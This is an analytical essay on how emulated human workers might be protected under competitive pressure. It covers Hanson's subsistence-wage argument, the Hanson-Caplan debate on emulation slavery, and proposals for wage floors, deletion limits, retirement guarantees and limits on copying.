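# Protecting emulated workers when jurisdictions and firms compete

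## What are emulated workers, and why would their wages fall?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think, talk and work as that person would. Nobody has built one, but writers on economics and philosophy have discussed emulations for more than thirty years. They do so because anyone with spare hardware could copy a worker who exists as a file, while most of what people know about labor markets depends on workers being slow and expensive to produce. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked out the consequences in the most detail. He expects unregulated competition to push the pay of emulated workers down to about the cost of the computers they run on.

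Various protections might prevent or soften that, such as a legal minimum standard of living, limits on copying and deletion, a guaranteed retirement, and self-government for groups of copies. All of them cost something, so a firm or country that didn't adopt them would gain an advantage over those that did. The size of that advantage depends on how wages are set.

### Emulations and other AI

In *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, an interview with the science site io9, Hanson described how a human brain could be emulated. A neuroscientist scans the brain in fine spatial and chemical detail. Modelers then write equations for how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing signals and internal changes. They connect these cell models in the pattern the scan recorded. If the scan and the models are good enough, the emulation responds to inputs as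 the original brain would, and with artificial eyes, ears and hands it could hold a conversation or a job.

Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how it thinks. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared the process to porting software: a programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding the program, so long as she understands its language. (He called an emulation an "upload" then, and later preferred "em".) Most AI research instead designs or trains a mind from scratch. Some of the resulting systems also imitate people, so they are easy to confuse with emulations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) classes a language model trained on somebody's diary as a simulation, because it matches the writer's outputs without the causes that produced them, whereas an emulation gets the same outputs by running the same internal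 causes. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the diary model would probably invent a memory, while an emulation would remember the event or report that it could not.

An employer who hires an emulated lawyer gets the original's legal skill along with the rest of the person, including the capacity to be tired, hopeful or ashamed. Hanson grants that some people will doubt that the emulation feels anything. But because it acts like the original brain, it must act as if it feels, and he expects this to convince many people that it does.

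By late 2026, brain emulation has got about as far as the fruit fly. In September, an international team published the wiring of a male fly's entire brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map to date according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Enthusiasts soon had the map "playing" video games. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber* that "we have not uploaded flies", because a wiring map leaves out, among much else, the exact strength of each connection. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues used a worm's wiring map to make a virtual fly walk convincingly, so lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain has been emulated. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human brain emulation is a few decades away.

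### Speed, copies and spurs

An emulation's speed depends on how much hardware its owner or employer rents for it. Twice the speed costs about twice as much, and in *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), Hanson expects this to hold at least from a million times slower than human speed to a million times faster. He guesses that most working emulations would run at around 1,000 times human speed.

Emulations can run faster or slower than humans, so calendar time differs from subjective time, which is time as the emulation experiences it. At 1,000 times human speed, an eight-hour working day takes 29 seconds of calendar time, and a century of experience takes about five weeks. At a thousandth of human speed, a calendar year feels like less than nine hours. Running an emulation for that year costs a thousandth as much as at human speed, which makes retirement at low speed cheap.

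Copying an emulation produces a second one with the same memories and habits, and the two diverge from then on. All the copies of one person make up a copy clan. Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages in an emulation economy. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he said that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred humans.

Much of that labor would come from spurs, which are copies that an emulation makes for one short task and that end or retire afterward. A worker who works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware for twenty-four, while a copy who works eight hours and then stops needs it for only eight, so each hour of work costs a third as much. Hanson estimates that the saving in practice is a factor of two or three, though the employer loses whatever the spur would have learned from the task. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages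 of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes a variant from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which an employer saves a snapshot of a worker while she is rested and keen, deletes the running copy when she tires, and starts again from the snapshot. Storage would not prevent this, since Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive a copy of themselves every five subjective minutes.

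### How copying sets the wage

Hanson's 1994 essay already contains the core of the wage argument. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, who would start with none of her possessions and would have to find her own work. The lawyer might reasonably agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, which it would be if a contract lawyer's wage covered some minimum standard of living. If the wage is far enough above that minimum, a lender can instead advance the price of the copy's brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan from her earnings and still be glad to exist.

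Each new copy of the lawyer adds to the supply of legal work and lowers the wage a little. Copying continues until the wage falls to the least she will accept for a copy. Sotala describes the same stopping point from the investor's side, where copying is profitable until a copy earns no more than the upkeep of its hardware.

Suppose, for illustration, that hardware rents for $10 a day and contract lawyers earn $100. One emulated lawyer wants $40 a day beyond her hardware, for leisure and comforts, so she stops making copies once the wage drops to $50. Another is content with $5. He keeps making copies after she stops, and the wage sinks toward $15, at which point she and everyone who shares her standards leave the trade. More contract lawyers are working than before, and a large share of them are copies of him. The wage depends on a few competent people with low demands, not on the typical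 lawyer's standards, though Hanson specifies in a footnote that there must be enough of these people that they cannot conspire to keep their wages high. Wages would also fall in a trade that no emulation yet knows, because if its wage exceeds the minimum by more than the cost of learning it, somebody will finance copies to learn it.

Hanson himself raises the objection that few of the people who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence wages. He answers that those who accept low wages would be copied more, and that lenders, who want to be repaid, would look for capable candidates with extreme or pliable preferences. I am less confident in this step than in the first, because nobody knows how many excellent lawyers or engineers would accept such wages. But lenders could search the whole human population, and they need to find only a handful of people in each trade.

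Wages stop falling when a further cut in living standards would make a worker so much less productive that she could no longer afford even the poorer life. In this account, workers keep rest and pleasure to the extent that these raise output enough to cover their cost.

In the io9 interview Hanson compressed the result into a sum, which in symbols is

w = h + T/N + p

Here w is the wage in a job, h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training one emulation for that job, N is the number of copies who share the training, and p is the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Training that costs a million dollars adds only one dollar per worker when a million copies share it. The extra payoff p matters most in the early days. If the best lawyer is far better than the second best, her clan can charge more because of the difference.

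As I read *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages will have fallen to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities by the time 1,000 people have been scanned to produce emulations that compete for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated minds are available. The scans and the adjustments both supply close rivals, which shrinks p. At the invented prices above, the estimate allows a wage of up to about $40 a day. Hanson calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

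The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed the book on Econlib, calls Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but thinks it would hold once minds can be copied like software. According to a passage he quotes, wages would be low if enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings and they have not organized to avoid competing with one another. Pay would also hardly vary with talent, according to the passage, because the most gifted emulation is as easy to copy as any other. Firms would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today.

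The mechanism works the same way whether emulations own themselves or belong to someone else. Hanson points out that supply and demand determine the price of labor but not who receives it, and adds that slavery yields little profit when wages are near subsistence. Life on such a wage would not necessarily be bad, since poor emulations would not go hungry or get sick, and comfortable virtual surroundings cost little compared with the hardware that runs a brain.

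### Growth

The copying that lowers wages also makes the economy grow faster. Hanson's short article *Brain emulation economies* (Angle, 2015) explains why. Today factories can turn out machines quickly, but nobody can turn out skilled workers quickly, so each additional machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less output. In the standard textbook model, where capital earns about a third of income, doubling the machines alone raises output by about 26 percent, while doubling both machines and workers doubles output. An emulation economy could keep doubling both, because factories could make workers too.

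The world economy has recently doubled about every fifteen years. Hanson's article suggests that an emulation economy might double in a month, a week or even less, and *The Age of Em* estimates a few weeks. He bases these estimates partly on the time today's factories would need to reproduce their own mass and partly on the historical jumps in growth from foraging to farming to industry. The factory figure is better evidence, since two past jumps are a weak basis for a trend. If the economy doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times larger after a year, and legislators would have very little time to notice a problem and respond.

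### The assumptions behind the baseline

Hanson told io9 that many jurisdictions would eventually regulate many things. But he assumes low regulation in his analysis because that scenario is easier to analyze, and because he thinks places with disadvantageous rules would lose out to competitors. His book only briefly considers variations such as laws that restrict copying and stronger global governance. The blog Slate Star Codex quotes him as expecting his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent without that condition.

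One of those assumptions, that other AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrive, now looks doubtful. Hanson had asked veteran AI researchers how far their subfields had come in twenty years, and they typically answered five to ten percent of the way, a pace at which the rest would take centuries. Progress has since been far faster, and in late 2026 AI not based on brain scans is much closer to doing most human jobs than emulation is. If such AI can draft contracts for less than the hardware cost of an emulated lawyer, no firm will hire her at a wage she can live on, and the argument above fails. Hanson had already conceded in the 1994 essay that the era of emulations might end once human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs. The question of how to protect emulated workers therefore arises only if emulations are, at least for a time and in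 some trades, the cheapest way to get the work done.

### Where a regulator could step in

The law could intervene at each step from scan to wage. A government could license scanning, which would keep p high by limiting the number of originals, though the gains would go to the few clans that exist. It could also restrict or tax copying itself. Hanson preferred a tax to a ban, with the proceeds going to those who would otherwise lose, but noted that, if each copy is counted separately, such a tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich.

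A state could also slow this process in a less obvious way, by refusing to enforce loans against copies. The penniless copy in the lawyer story needs a lender, and the lender needs courts that will enforce the debt. However, a rich clan could still finance its own growth.

The law could also fix the wage directly. Hanson accepts that a minimum wage could raise pay, but he expects employers to evade it with hidden copies, and to try harder the further it is above the market wage. Rules about what happens after work would instead raise the cost of running each spur. If every spur had a right to sixteen hours of rest at working speed, the hardware cost of an hour's work would triple, while a right to retire at a thousandth of that speed would add very little cost per calendar year. Low wages also depend on the second assumption, that workers don't organize, which a law letting clans bargain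 together would undermine. The most direct remedy is a global limit on copying. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could keep wages up, but only with strong surveillance, which he thinks would be hard to manage.

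## What protections have been proposed, and against what harms?

Writers on emulation disagree about how much protection emulated workers would need. Hanson expects low pay and long hours but not much suffering, while Caplan expects most emulations to be slaves. The two debated this in blog posts in the summer of 2016.

The emulations Hanson describes must work most of the time, perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. But they would not go hungry or fall ill, and he sees no need for them to suffer pain or unexpected death. He argues that being poor would hurt them less than it hurts people in a rich country, because nearly everyone around them would be poor too. Employers in advanced industries almost never inflict pain on workers now, and he takes this as a sign that pain motivates those workers badly.

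### Would owners use pain?

Caplan thinks the last inference fails. He argues that employers avoid torturing free workers because those workers would quit. An owner whose workers cannot quit could threaten them with pain, exhaustion or deletion, and carry out the threat often enough to make it credible. His main example is the Soviet nuclear program, whose scientists feared execution if they failed to produce a bomb.

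Hanson replied that slaves in Soviet and Nazi camps produced little, and that threats of pain seem to help only in routine, physical work. He preferred to compare emulations with the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody tries to motivate with torture. Caplan answered that the camps existed to crush enemies, not to maximize output, and that motivation research is done on people who are free to leave.

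Caplan is right that research on free staff, whom employers rarely torture, is weak evidence of how owners would treat unfree staff. But his own evidence is also weak. The Soviet case shows only that people can do difficult work under terror, since the American scientists who built the first atomic bomb worked at least as fast without the threat of execution.

Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* reviews the ways owners have controlled slaves. Under full control, the owner dictates each action and threatens pain, as with galley rowers, miners and cotton pickers. Domestic slaves and slaves in complex jobs more often kept some discretion, and sometimes some income. Other owners let slaves choose their work in return for a fixed payment or a share of earnings, or sold slaves to themselves or their families. Hanson concludes that pain probably raised output on plantations but not in work that needs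 judgment. He expects full control of emulated workers to be rare because most of their jobs would need judgment. He concedes that it would suit some jobs, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill all of those jobs.

In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Hansen (2016) called Hanson's review too quick and some of its statements simply wrong. The first passage he quotes puts slaves at about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South, but the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as slaves. Hanson uses the rarity of slavery as evidence that it seldom pays, so the error weakens his case. His concession about copying weakens it further, because if only one job in a hundred suited full control, an economy of a trillion emulations would still contain ten billion slaves.

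Caplan (2016) argues that slave owners often used rewards because they could not tell how much each slave was able to do. An owner who executed everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have killed nine-tenths of his workforce. Copying would remove that difficulty. Caplan imagines an employer who makes a few dozen copies of a worker, gives them life-or-death incentives, records the best they can do, and then threatens every other copy with pain for falling short of it.

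This could work for a task that stays the same, but it works less well when the task changes or when an hour's output is hard to grade. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that an owner who inspects fast emulations once a day would see them only about once every three of their years. The owner could appoint emulated overseers who run at the same speed, but McCluskey expects those overseers to feel for their staff much as human managers do.

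A slave owner gains the difference between what a free worker would earn and what a slave costs to keep. Hanson, in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, takes an example from the economist Paul Krugman. Serfdom had withered in the crowded Europe of 1300, when free labor was cheap, but Russian landowners imposed it in the 16th century, when newly opened land made labor scarce. Emulations on Malthusian wages would resemble the crowded Europeans, so enslaving them would gain owners little. Caplan objects that a worker's power to quit has massive effects on who gets the income. That is true when wages are far above upkeep, but much less so when they are close to it. Emulations' wages may not be very close to upkeep, though. If hardware costs $10 a day and free workers earn $40, which Hanson's own estimate allows, the owner of a million slaves gains up to $30 million a day, less the cost of guarding them.

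Hanson's point about profit is also an argument against a minimum wage for emulated workers. He expects a minimum wage to invite hidden copies, who could be slaves, and he would rather let wages fall. This is a reason to doubt a high minimum wage that nobody can enforce, but it doesn't justify permitting torture or forced copying.

Caplan expects most people, and therefore most courts, to treat emulations somewhat like characters in a video game. Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must already regard emulations as people and expect decent treatment, unless someone kills them against their will. This protects the volunteers when they sign, but does less for a copy made years later from a sold or stolen file.

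Caplan also expects owners to choose docile people to copy, since docile slaves need no torture. Hanson replies in *My Caplan Turing Test* that either rebellions are frequent and expensive, which makes slavery a bad bargain, or docility isn't worth much. This argument is weaker than it seems, because an owner has to find a docile and able person only once and can spread the cost of the search over a million copies. Hanson's stronger argument is that docile people may be poor at work that needs initiative.

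Caplan does not think this would be a tragedy, because he believes emulations would not be conscious. His forecast should worry mainly people who disagree with him about that.

Neither Hanson nor Caplan has shown how common slavery would be, but a ban on pain and forced labor makes sense on either forecast. Few employers would want to break it if Hanson is right, and emulations would badly need it if Caplan is right. Rules on pay and hours are harder to defend this way, because even Hanson expects employers to have a strong motive to break them.

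### Hours, pay and computing time

James Hughes, a bioethicist, proposed several protections in an email debate with Hanson, published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007). He wanted minimum wages and a 50-hour limit on the working week, even for people who take drugs that let them do without sleep. Collective bargaining laws would require employers to negotiate with organized workers and would reserve at least 30 percent of each emulation's processor cycles for its own unpaid activities. He also wanted to outlaw drugs and chips that make workers loyal, as earlier laws had abolished serfdom and company towns. He favored redistribution from rich to poor as well, including a basic income.

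The hours rule and the cycles rule protect different workers. If an employer runs an emulation continuously, a 50-hour work week leaves her 118 other hours. After 56 hours of sleep she still has 62 to herself, or 37 percent of the week, so the cycles rule adds nothing for her. A spur that works for eight hours and then ends never comes near a weekly limit, so the hours rule doesn't help it, but the cycles rule would oblige the employer to run it for nearly three and a half more hours for the spur's own purposes.

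Counting cycles also works at any speed, because 30 percent of an emulation's cycles is always 30 percent of its experience. Rules in hours and dollars have to specify which clock they use. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023), holds that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, which suggests using the worker's own clock. The paper offers its propositions tentatively, but this one is hard to reject here. At 1,000 times human speed, a worker who puts in 50 calendar hours experiences 5.7 years of work without a break. If her employer pays her once per calendar month, she experiences about 83 years between paydays.

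Minimum wages have the same problem. Suppose the legal minimum is $20 per calendar hour. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed does 1,000 hours of work in that time and can legally be paid two cents for each, while its hardware costs 1,000 times as much as it would at human speed. An emulation running at a thousandth of human speed needs 1,000 calendar hours to do one hour's work, for which its employer owes $20,000. The rule would leave the fast workers unprotected and price the slow ones out of work. A minimum per subjective hour would guarantee both the same minimum pay for each hour of work they experience.

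Benefits for people who are not working need to be fixed per calendar month. If the state paid a basic income per subjective hour, a recipient could raise the payment a thousandfold by running a thousand times faster. She could spend the monthly sum on speed or on anything else.

A living-standard floor can be defined more exactly as a set of requirements on whoever runs an emulated worker. For every subjective hour of work, the operator must pay at least a set amount above the hardware cost. The operator must also let the worker spend a set share of her subjective time not working for the operator, and may not inflict pain on her or tamper with her loyalties. If the set amount is zero, the floor protects leisure and conditions but not income.

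### When the workers are the employer's own copies

Hanson put a hard case to Hughes in which hardware for one emulation costs $1 a year and the law has raised the minimum wage to $100 a year. John Smith, an emulation, wants to start a business that needs 10,000 employees. Hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year. He could instead copy himself 10,000 times for $10,000 a year, plus whatever he spends to hide the computers. The copies share his plans, so they are unlikely to complain.

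It is unclear whether John Smith employs anyone. If the law treats his copy clan as one person, he is rich and self-employed, and no copy has a claim to a minimum wage. If each copy is a separate person, he has 10,000 employees who each earn a hundredth of the legal minimum. Hughes called this choice a serious problem for the future and had no solution. Hanson leaned toward treating copies separately because they would soon diverge. Hughes agreed, except where copies stay so tightly linked that they never become separate selves.

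A living-standard floor seems to require treating copies of the same person as separate people. If a few clans earn most of the wages, as Hanson expects, a law that exempted work within a clan would exempt much of the labor market, and every firm would have a reason to reorganize itself as a clan. The simplest rule makes whoever controls the hardware responsible for the worker running on it, even if the two were once the same person. If John Smith controlled the hardware his copies ran on, he would have to provide the floor even if they asked him not to. Whether clans could be trusted to look after their own members is a separate question.

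### Consent to work and to copying

Bostrom and Shulman propose that nobody should put an AI to work without first getting its informed consent, if it is capable of giving it. The digital minds their principles cover include brain emulations. They also list involuntary copying among the harms that could happen unseen inside a computer, and compare the piracy of a digital mind to kidnapping and human trafficking. Hanson had already worried in 1994 that pirates who stole even one copy of an emulation might make millions more and torture them into working in hidden places.

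Consent to copying raises a difficulty that consent to a job does not, because the original agrees and the copy lives with the consequences. The contract lawyer in Hanson's story asks whether her copy's life would be worth living, but nothing forces a person to ask that. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant observed that some egoists don't identify with their copies at all and would agree to copying with no assurances about what happened to the copies. A stricter rule could require the original to accept for herself any terms she accepts for the copy.

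Employers could also manufacture consent. A firm could start a hundred copies of an engineer from one saved state, make a different pitch to each, keep the copy who says yes and delete the other ninety-nine. Her signature would be genuine but very weak evidence of free consent. Hanson described a harsher version, in which investors combine something like drugs or torture with repeated experiments from identical starting points to produce workers with the values they want. He did not advocate this and thought ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

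Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a person inspect later changes to her mind and approve or veto them. In the engineer's case, someone would wake the version saved before the first pitch and show her what she had later agreed to. This would catch crude manipulation, provided someone other than the employer keeps the saved state.

If an emulated worker is compliant by nature, her earlier saved states would not object either. A superb engineer who loves the work and asks for almost nothing in return could fill her trade with copies of herself. Bostrom and Shulman warn that copies of an unusually compliant person could form an enormous exploited underclass, and they conclude that informed consent is not reliably sufficient. They add that society should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created.

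That principle covers the engineer's copies only if they are miserable, and they may not be. A reader of one of Hanson's later posts imagined a person who by nature wanted only to clean houses for almost no pay. The reader thought that letting him do it would not be slavery, but was less sure whether anyone should knowingly create him. The clearest losers are the engineers who want evenings and weekends off and can no longer find work. A floor protects them only if the compliant engineer cannot waive it, so it has to override some sincere consent.

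A floor that raises wages a lot would prevent the vast majority of emulations from existing. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson argues that it is good to create people whose lives are worth living, so he counts every copy that a floor prevents as a reason against it, though not a decisive one. Hughes replies that only existing people have rights. He compares the floor with laws that sent children to school instead of to the fields and factories, and so made children less profitable to have. The comparison is good, and few people today mourn the children who were never born because of those laws. But it will not persuade someone who thinks, as Hanson does, that such children should count for something. The disagreement is about population ethics, and facts about emulations cannot resolve it.

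### Deletion, pausing, archiving and retirement

An employer who has finished with a worker can do several things that look much the same from outside.

| What the employer does | Does the worker go on experiencing? | What could run again later |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes her | No | Nothing, unless somebody kept an earlier copy |
| Pauses her | Not until somebody resumes her | All of her |
| Archives a copy of her, then deletes the running one | No | The worker as she was when the employer made the archive |
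| Retires her at slow speed | Yes, with little experience per calendar year | She never stops |

Spurs, copies made for a short task and then ended, are the hardest case. Suppose an emulated lawyer agrees at nine o'clock to make a spur that will read a contract for one subjective hour, report back and end. When the spur ends at ten as agreed, the lawyer still has every memory up to nine and loses only the spur's hour. In 1994 Hanson compared this loss to drinking too much and forgetting what happened at a party. He now expects emulations to regard a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. According to the summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 18*, however, turning off a copy is in a sense killing a person. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* also questions Hanson's view that deleting a copy a few hours old is a rather small loss.

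The doubt has a basis, because a woman who forgets a party is still the person who went to it, and she wakes up the next day. The spur does not wake up, and the lawyer who carries on did not live through the spur's hour with the contract. If it is enough that someone survives who shares all but an hour of the spur's life, only that hour is lost. If this particular stream of experience has to continue, the loss is whatever the spur would have lived through afterward. Bostrom and Shulman accept that moving a mind from one computer to another can count as survival. That doesn't settle the case, because a moved mind carries on from its last moment and nothing carries on from the spur's.

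Hanson expects emulations to take the relaxed view, because people who dislike ending would make fewer copies. This prediction gives the view little support, since the market would select for that attitude whether or not it is correct, just as it would select for the compliant engineer. Hughes cites David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, in which copies last 48 hours and still worry about whether they are separate people with a right to life.

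Even the forgetting view, which holds that a copy survives in the original, supports a limit on deletion, because losing an hour is trivial but losing thirty years would be a disaster. A deletion limit would therefore forbid destroying a running emulation unless a saved state of the same person remains that is no more than L subjective hours old. Somebody who holds the forgetting view might set L at 24, while somebody who thinks that ending a spur is a death would set it at zero, which allows pausing but not deletion. Archiving costs so little that an employer could meet even the zero limit by saving the spur's final state.

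A limit on deletions should come with two conditions. First, a spur should be able to change its mind. One that agreed at nine to be deleted at ten may have an idea at five to ten that it wants to keep, and an employer who must store its final state anyway can let it choose to be paused instead at little extra cost. Second, no one should be allowed to make deletion depend on performance, as Caplan's employer does. Being deleted at ten whatever happens is very different from being deleted at ten unless the work is good enough. The limit should still leave a worker free to end her own life, a right that Hanson expects emulations will usually have.

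Storage alone would not satisfy someone who regards the ending as a death, since a file that nobody runs has no experiences. The retirement guarantee goes further by obliging the employer, or a fund the employer has paid into, to keep running the worker after her job ends, at a stated minimum speed and for a stated time. It would matter for long careers as well as for spurs. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimated that a typical emulation would have to retire after about a century of subjective time.

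Guaranteed slow-speed retirement also bears on the dispute about slavery. Caplan's argument depends on workers who cannot quit. An emulation on a Malthusian wage has few savings, so when she leaves a job she soon cannot pay for the computer she runs on. Hanson's 1994 essay describes copies that run out of money and face eviction from their brains. The right to resign is of little use to such a worker unless she has another way to keep running, which slow-speed retirement would provide. Hanson notes that emulations could respond to poverty by running more slowly while remaining free.

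Running retired emulations slowly makes a retirement guarantee cheap but also fragile. Hanson suggests that the whole age of emulations might last only a year or two of calendar time, during which a retiree at a thousandth of human speed would experience between nine and eighteen hours. A guarantee of "indefinite" retirement could therefore deliver less than a day. Bostrom and Shulman make the related point that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept happening at their historical frequency but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them to live out a normal lifespan. To be worth much, a retirement guarantee has to specify an amount of subjective time, and the employer has to set the money aside before the worker starts.

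## Must copying be limited before other protections can work?

Living-standard floors, retirement funds and archives cost money for each emulation, so the total cost depends on the number of emulations. Some respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, thought copying might become the main way of making digital minds unless regulation restricts it. If the number of emulations can outgrow any budget, a government would have to limit copying before it could provide protections that the public pays for. Protections that a copy's creator or employer pays for mostly don't require this, because they make each copy more expensive and so limit numbers without any further rule.

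### Why public benefits run out

Suppose a state spends $1.5 billion a day on a basic income and divides it equally among 100 million residents, who get $15 each. Hardware for one emulation costs $10 a day. Anyone who makes a copy that only collects the payment gains $5 a day, so people keep making copies until there are 150 million residents and the payment has fallen to $10. If the state then doubles the budget, the payment rises to $20, but copying resumes until there are 300 million residents getting $10 each. With a budget F and a hardware cost h, the number of claimants settles at F/h and each gets h, so a larger budget increases the number of claimants without permanently raising anyone's income.

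Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, worry about what this would do to humans, who cannot live on an income that only covers an emulation's hardware. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the income as humans do, an equal payment would fall below human subsistence. A state could pay according to need instead, but most of the money would still go to digital minds, because a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

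*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that an unequal payment need not be unfair. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others cannot claim, and few people call this discrimination. That is a good answer on fairness, but it doesn't solve the budget problem. If the state promises $30 a day to every human and $12 to every emulation, each new emulation still earns its maker $2 a day and costs the state $12.

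Paying benefits per calendar month stops fast emulations from multiplying their income, but it rewards people who make slow ones. An emulation running at a thousandth of human speed costs a cent a day in hardware. At the original benefit rate of $15 a day, somebody could register many such copies and make $14.99 a day on each.

Employers would also gain much of the benefit paid to emulations with jobs. A copy willing to work for a total of $15 a day could take a job at $9 if the state paid her $6, and competition among such copies would push the wage down to $9.

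Rich countries run a similar risk when they support any child whose parents cannot, but they can sustain this because people have children slowly. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that child support would quickly collapse if parents could create any number of children and some were persistently more willing to do so than others. The system would fail even if most people behaved responsibly. *Superintelligence 17*, the online reading group's summary of an earlier part of Bostrom's book, explains that those who reproduce most make up a growing share of the population until resources run out. It adds that this doesn't happen if newcomers draw on their parents' resources instead of a common pool.

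A state could also protect its budget by giving copies no new claims on it. Bostrom and colleagues describe such a rule for votes, under which a voter who makes a copy splits her vote with it, so her clan's voting power stays the same. If the same rule applied to the basic income, a person entitled to $15 who made two copies would split it with them, leaving each of the three with $5, which is too little to pay for hardware.

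A closed list of recipients works much better for humans, who cannot copy themselves. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 percent of world output would give every human $40,000 a year once the economy had grown 50- to 75-fold. That takes about six doublings, or half a year if the economy doubles every month. Growth can make a generous income affordable for a fixed group, but never for every emulation that anyone chooses to make. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a state must either favor humans over digital minds with equal moral status and greater need, restrict the copying of digital minds, or do some of both.

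### When the creator or employer pays

A living-standard floor makes whoever runs an emulation pay for her to live decently, so her existence doesn't strain a public budget. If the floor requires pay of $50 a day, an employer will make a copy only for work worth at least that much.

How many emulations would remain depends on how strongly employers respond to the price of labor. Economists measure this by the elasticity of labor demand, the percentage fall in the number of workers employers want when the wage rises by 1 percent. Suppose the elasticity is a constant e, and the law holds the wage at k times the hardware cost. Then the workforce, as a share of what it would be at a wage equal to the hardware cost, is

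N(k)/N(1) = k^(−e)

| Elasticity e | Workforce left at twice the hardware cost | Workforce left at ten times the hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows the elasticity for an emulation economy. The textbook model in which capital earns a third of income implies an elasticity of 3 if the stock of machines stays fixed, so the bottom row is not an extreme case.

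The reward for cheating also grows with k. An employer who hides an illegal copy saves k − 1 times her hardware cost, which is an amount equal to that cost when k is 2 and nine times that cost when k is 10. Hanson's warning about hidden slaves uses the tenfold ratio, with a copy that costs $10 a year and a market wage of $100. He told Hughes that he could hardly imagine regulation raising wages more than tenfold, from perhaps $1 a year to $10. He gave no calculation for this limit, and it depends on how well inspectors could find hidden copies.

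These figures bear on the debate between Hanson and Hughes. In 2006, when China still limited many couples to one child, Hanson wrote that emulations could escape low wages only under "population controls on uploads far more Draconian than those in China today". Hughes asked why the same was not true of human wages, which governments had raised with minimum wages, safety laws and taxes. Hanson answered that such laws would themselves keep most emulations from existing if they raised wages a lot. Hughes agreed, and made his comparison with child-labor laws.

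Hughes's question deserves a fuller answer than Hanson gave. A human priced out of a job by a minimum wage still exists and is unemployed. Employers make emulations to fill jobs, so most of the emulations a minimum wage would price out would never be made. Emulations who already exist when it takes effect are an exception, and they would need retirement funds. Hanson is therefore right that there would be fewer emulations, but the state would only need to enforce a rule about pay, not decide who may reproduce.

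Hanson also said that stopping the selection of people who accept hard lives would require severely limiting the number of copies of each person. A floor removes some of this selection, since workers can no longer win jobs by asking for less than the floor. Employers could still fill a whole trade with copies of the most productive or most obedient person. Hughes thought that society could encourage or require other traits.

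A limit on copies per person would restrict copying directly, but it would make workers less able on average and more expensive to train. If the law allowed 10,000 copies of anyone, a workforce of a billion would need 100,000 originals, most of them less able than the best few hundred. Training that costs $1 million would add $100 to the cost of each worker if 10,000 copies shared it, compared with $1 if a million did.

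### Ways to limit copying

Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to test most people's reaction that limits on reproduction are monstrous. In it, humans can pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Some people would have huge numbers of children they could not support, and the welfare system would soon be bankrupt. They expect that societies would then restrict reproduction, perhaps by requiring would-be parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or by allocating permits under a quota. If such rules would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce this quickly, they may also be acceptable for digital minds who can.

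The comparison works well for copies who would need public support. It is weaker for emulated workers, because a copied lawyer, unlike a baby, can start earning its keep at once. Copies who support themselves don't bankrupt anybody, but they lower the wages of others in their trade, so the case for limiting them has to rest on that effect. People today seldom accept lower wages as a reason to restrict births, though they have never faced a labor force that could double in a week.

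A ban on copying would leave only as many emulations as there are scanned people, and they could charge high wages. It would have to apply only to running copies, because emulations need saved copies as protection against accidents and deletion. Hanson argued in 1994 that without world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay copying until some country allowed it. Even under a world government, he argued, people might use cryptography to hide copies. He thought delay would make matters worse because hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first few emulations could multiply faster once copying began and would leave less room for latecomers.

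If a quota limits only the number of running emulations, employers will run each one faster, and wages will fall almost as much as they would without the quota. A million emulations at 1,000 times human speed do as much work as a billion at human speed. A quota meant to support wages therefore has to limit subjective hours of work. Emulations could still retire at slow speed under such a quota, since retirees don't work.

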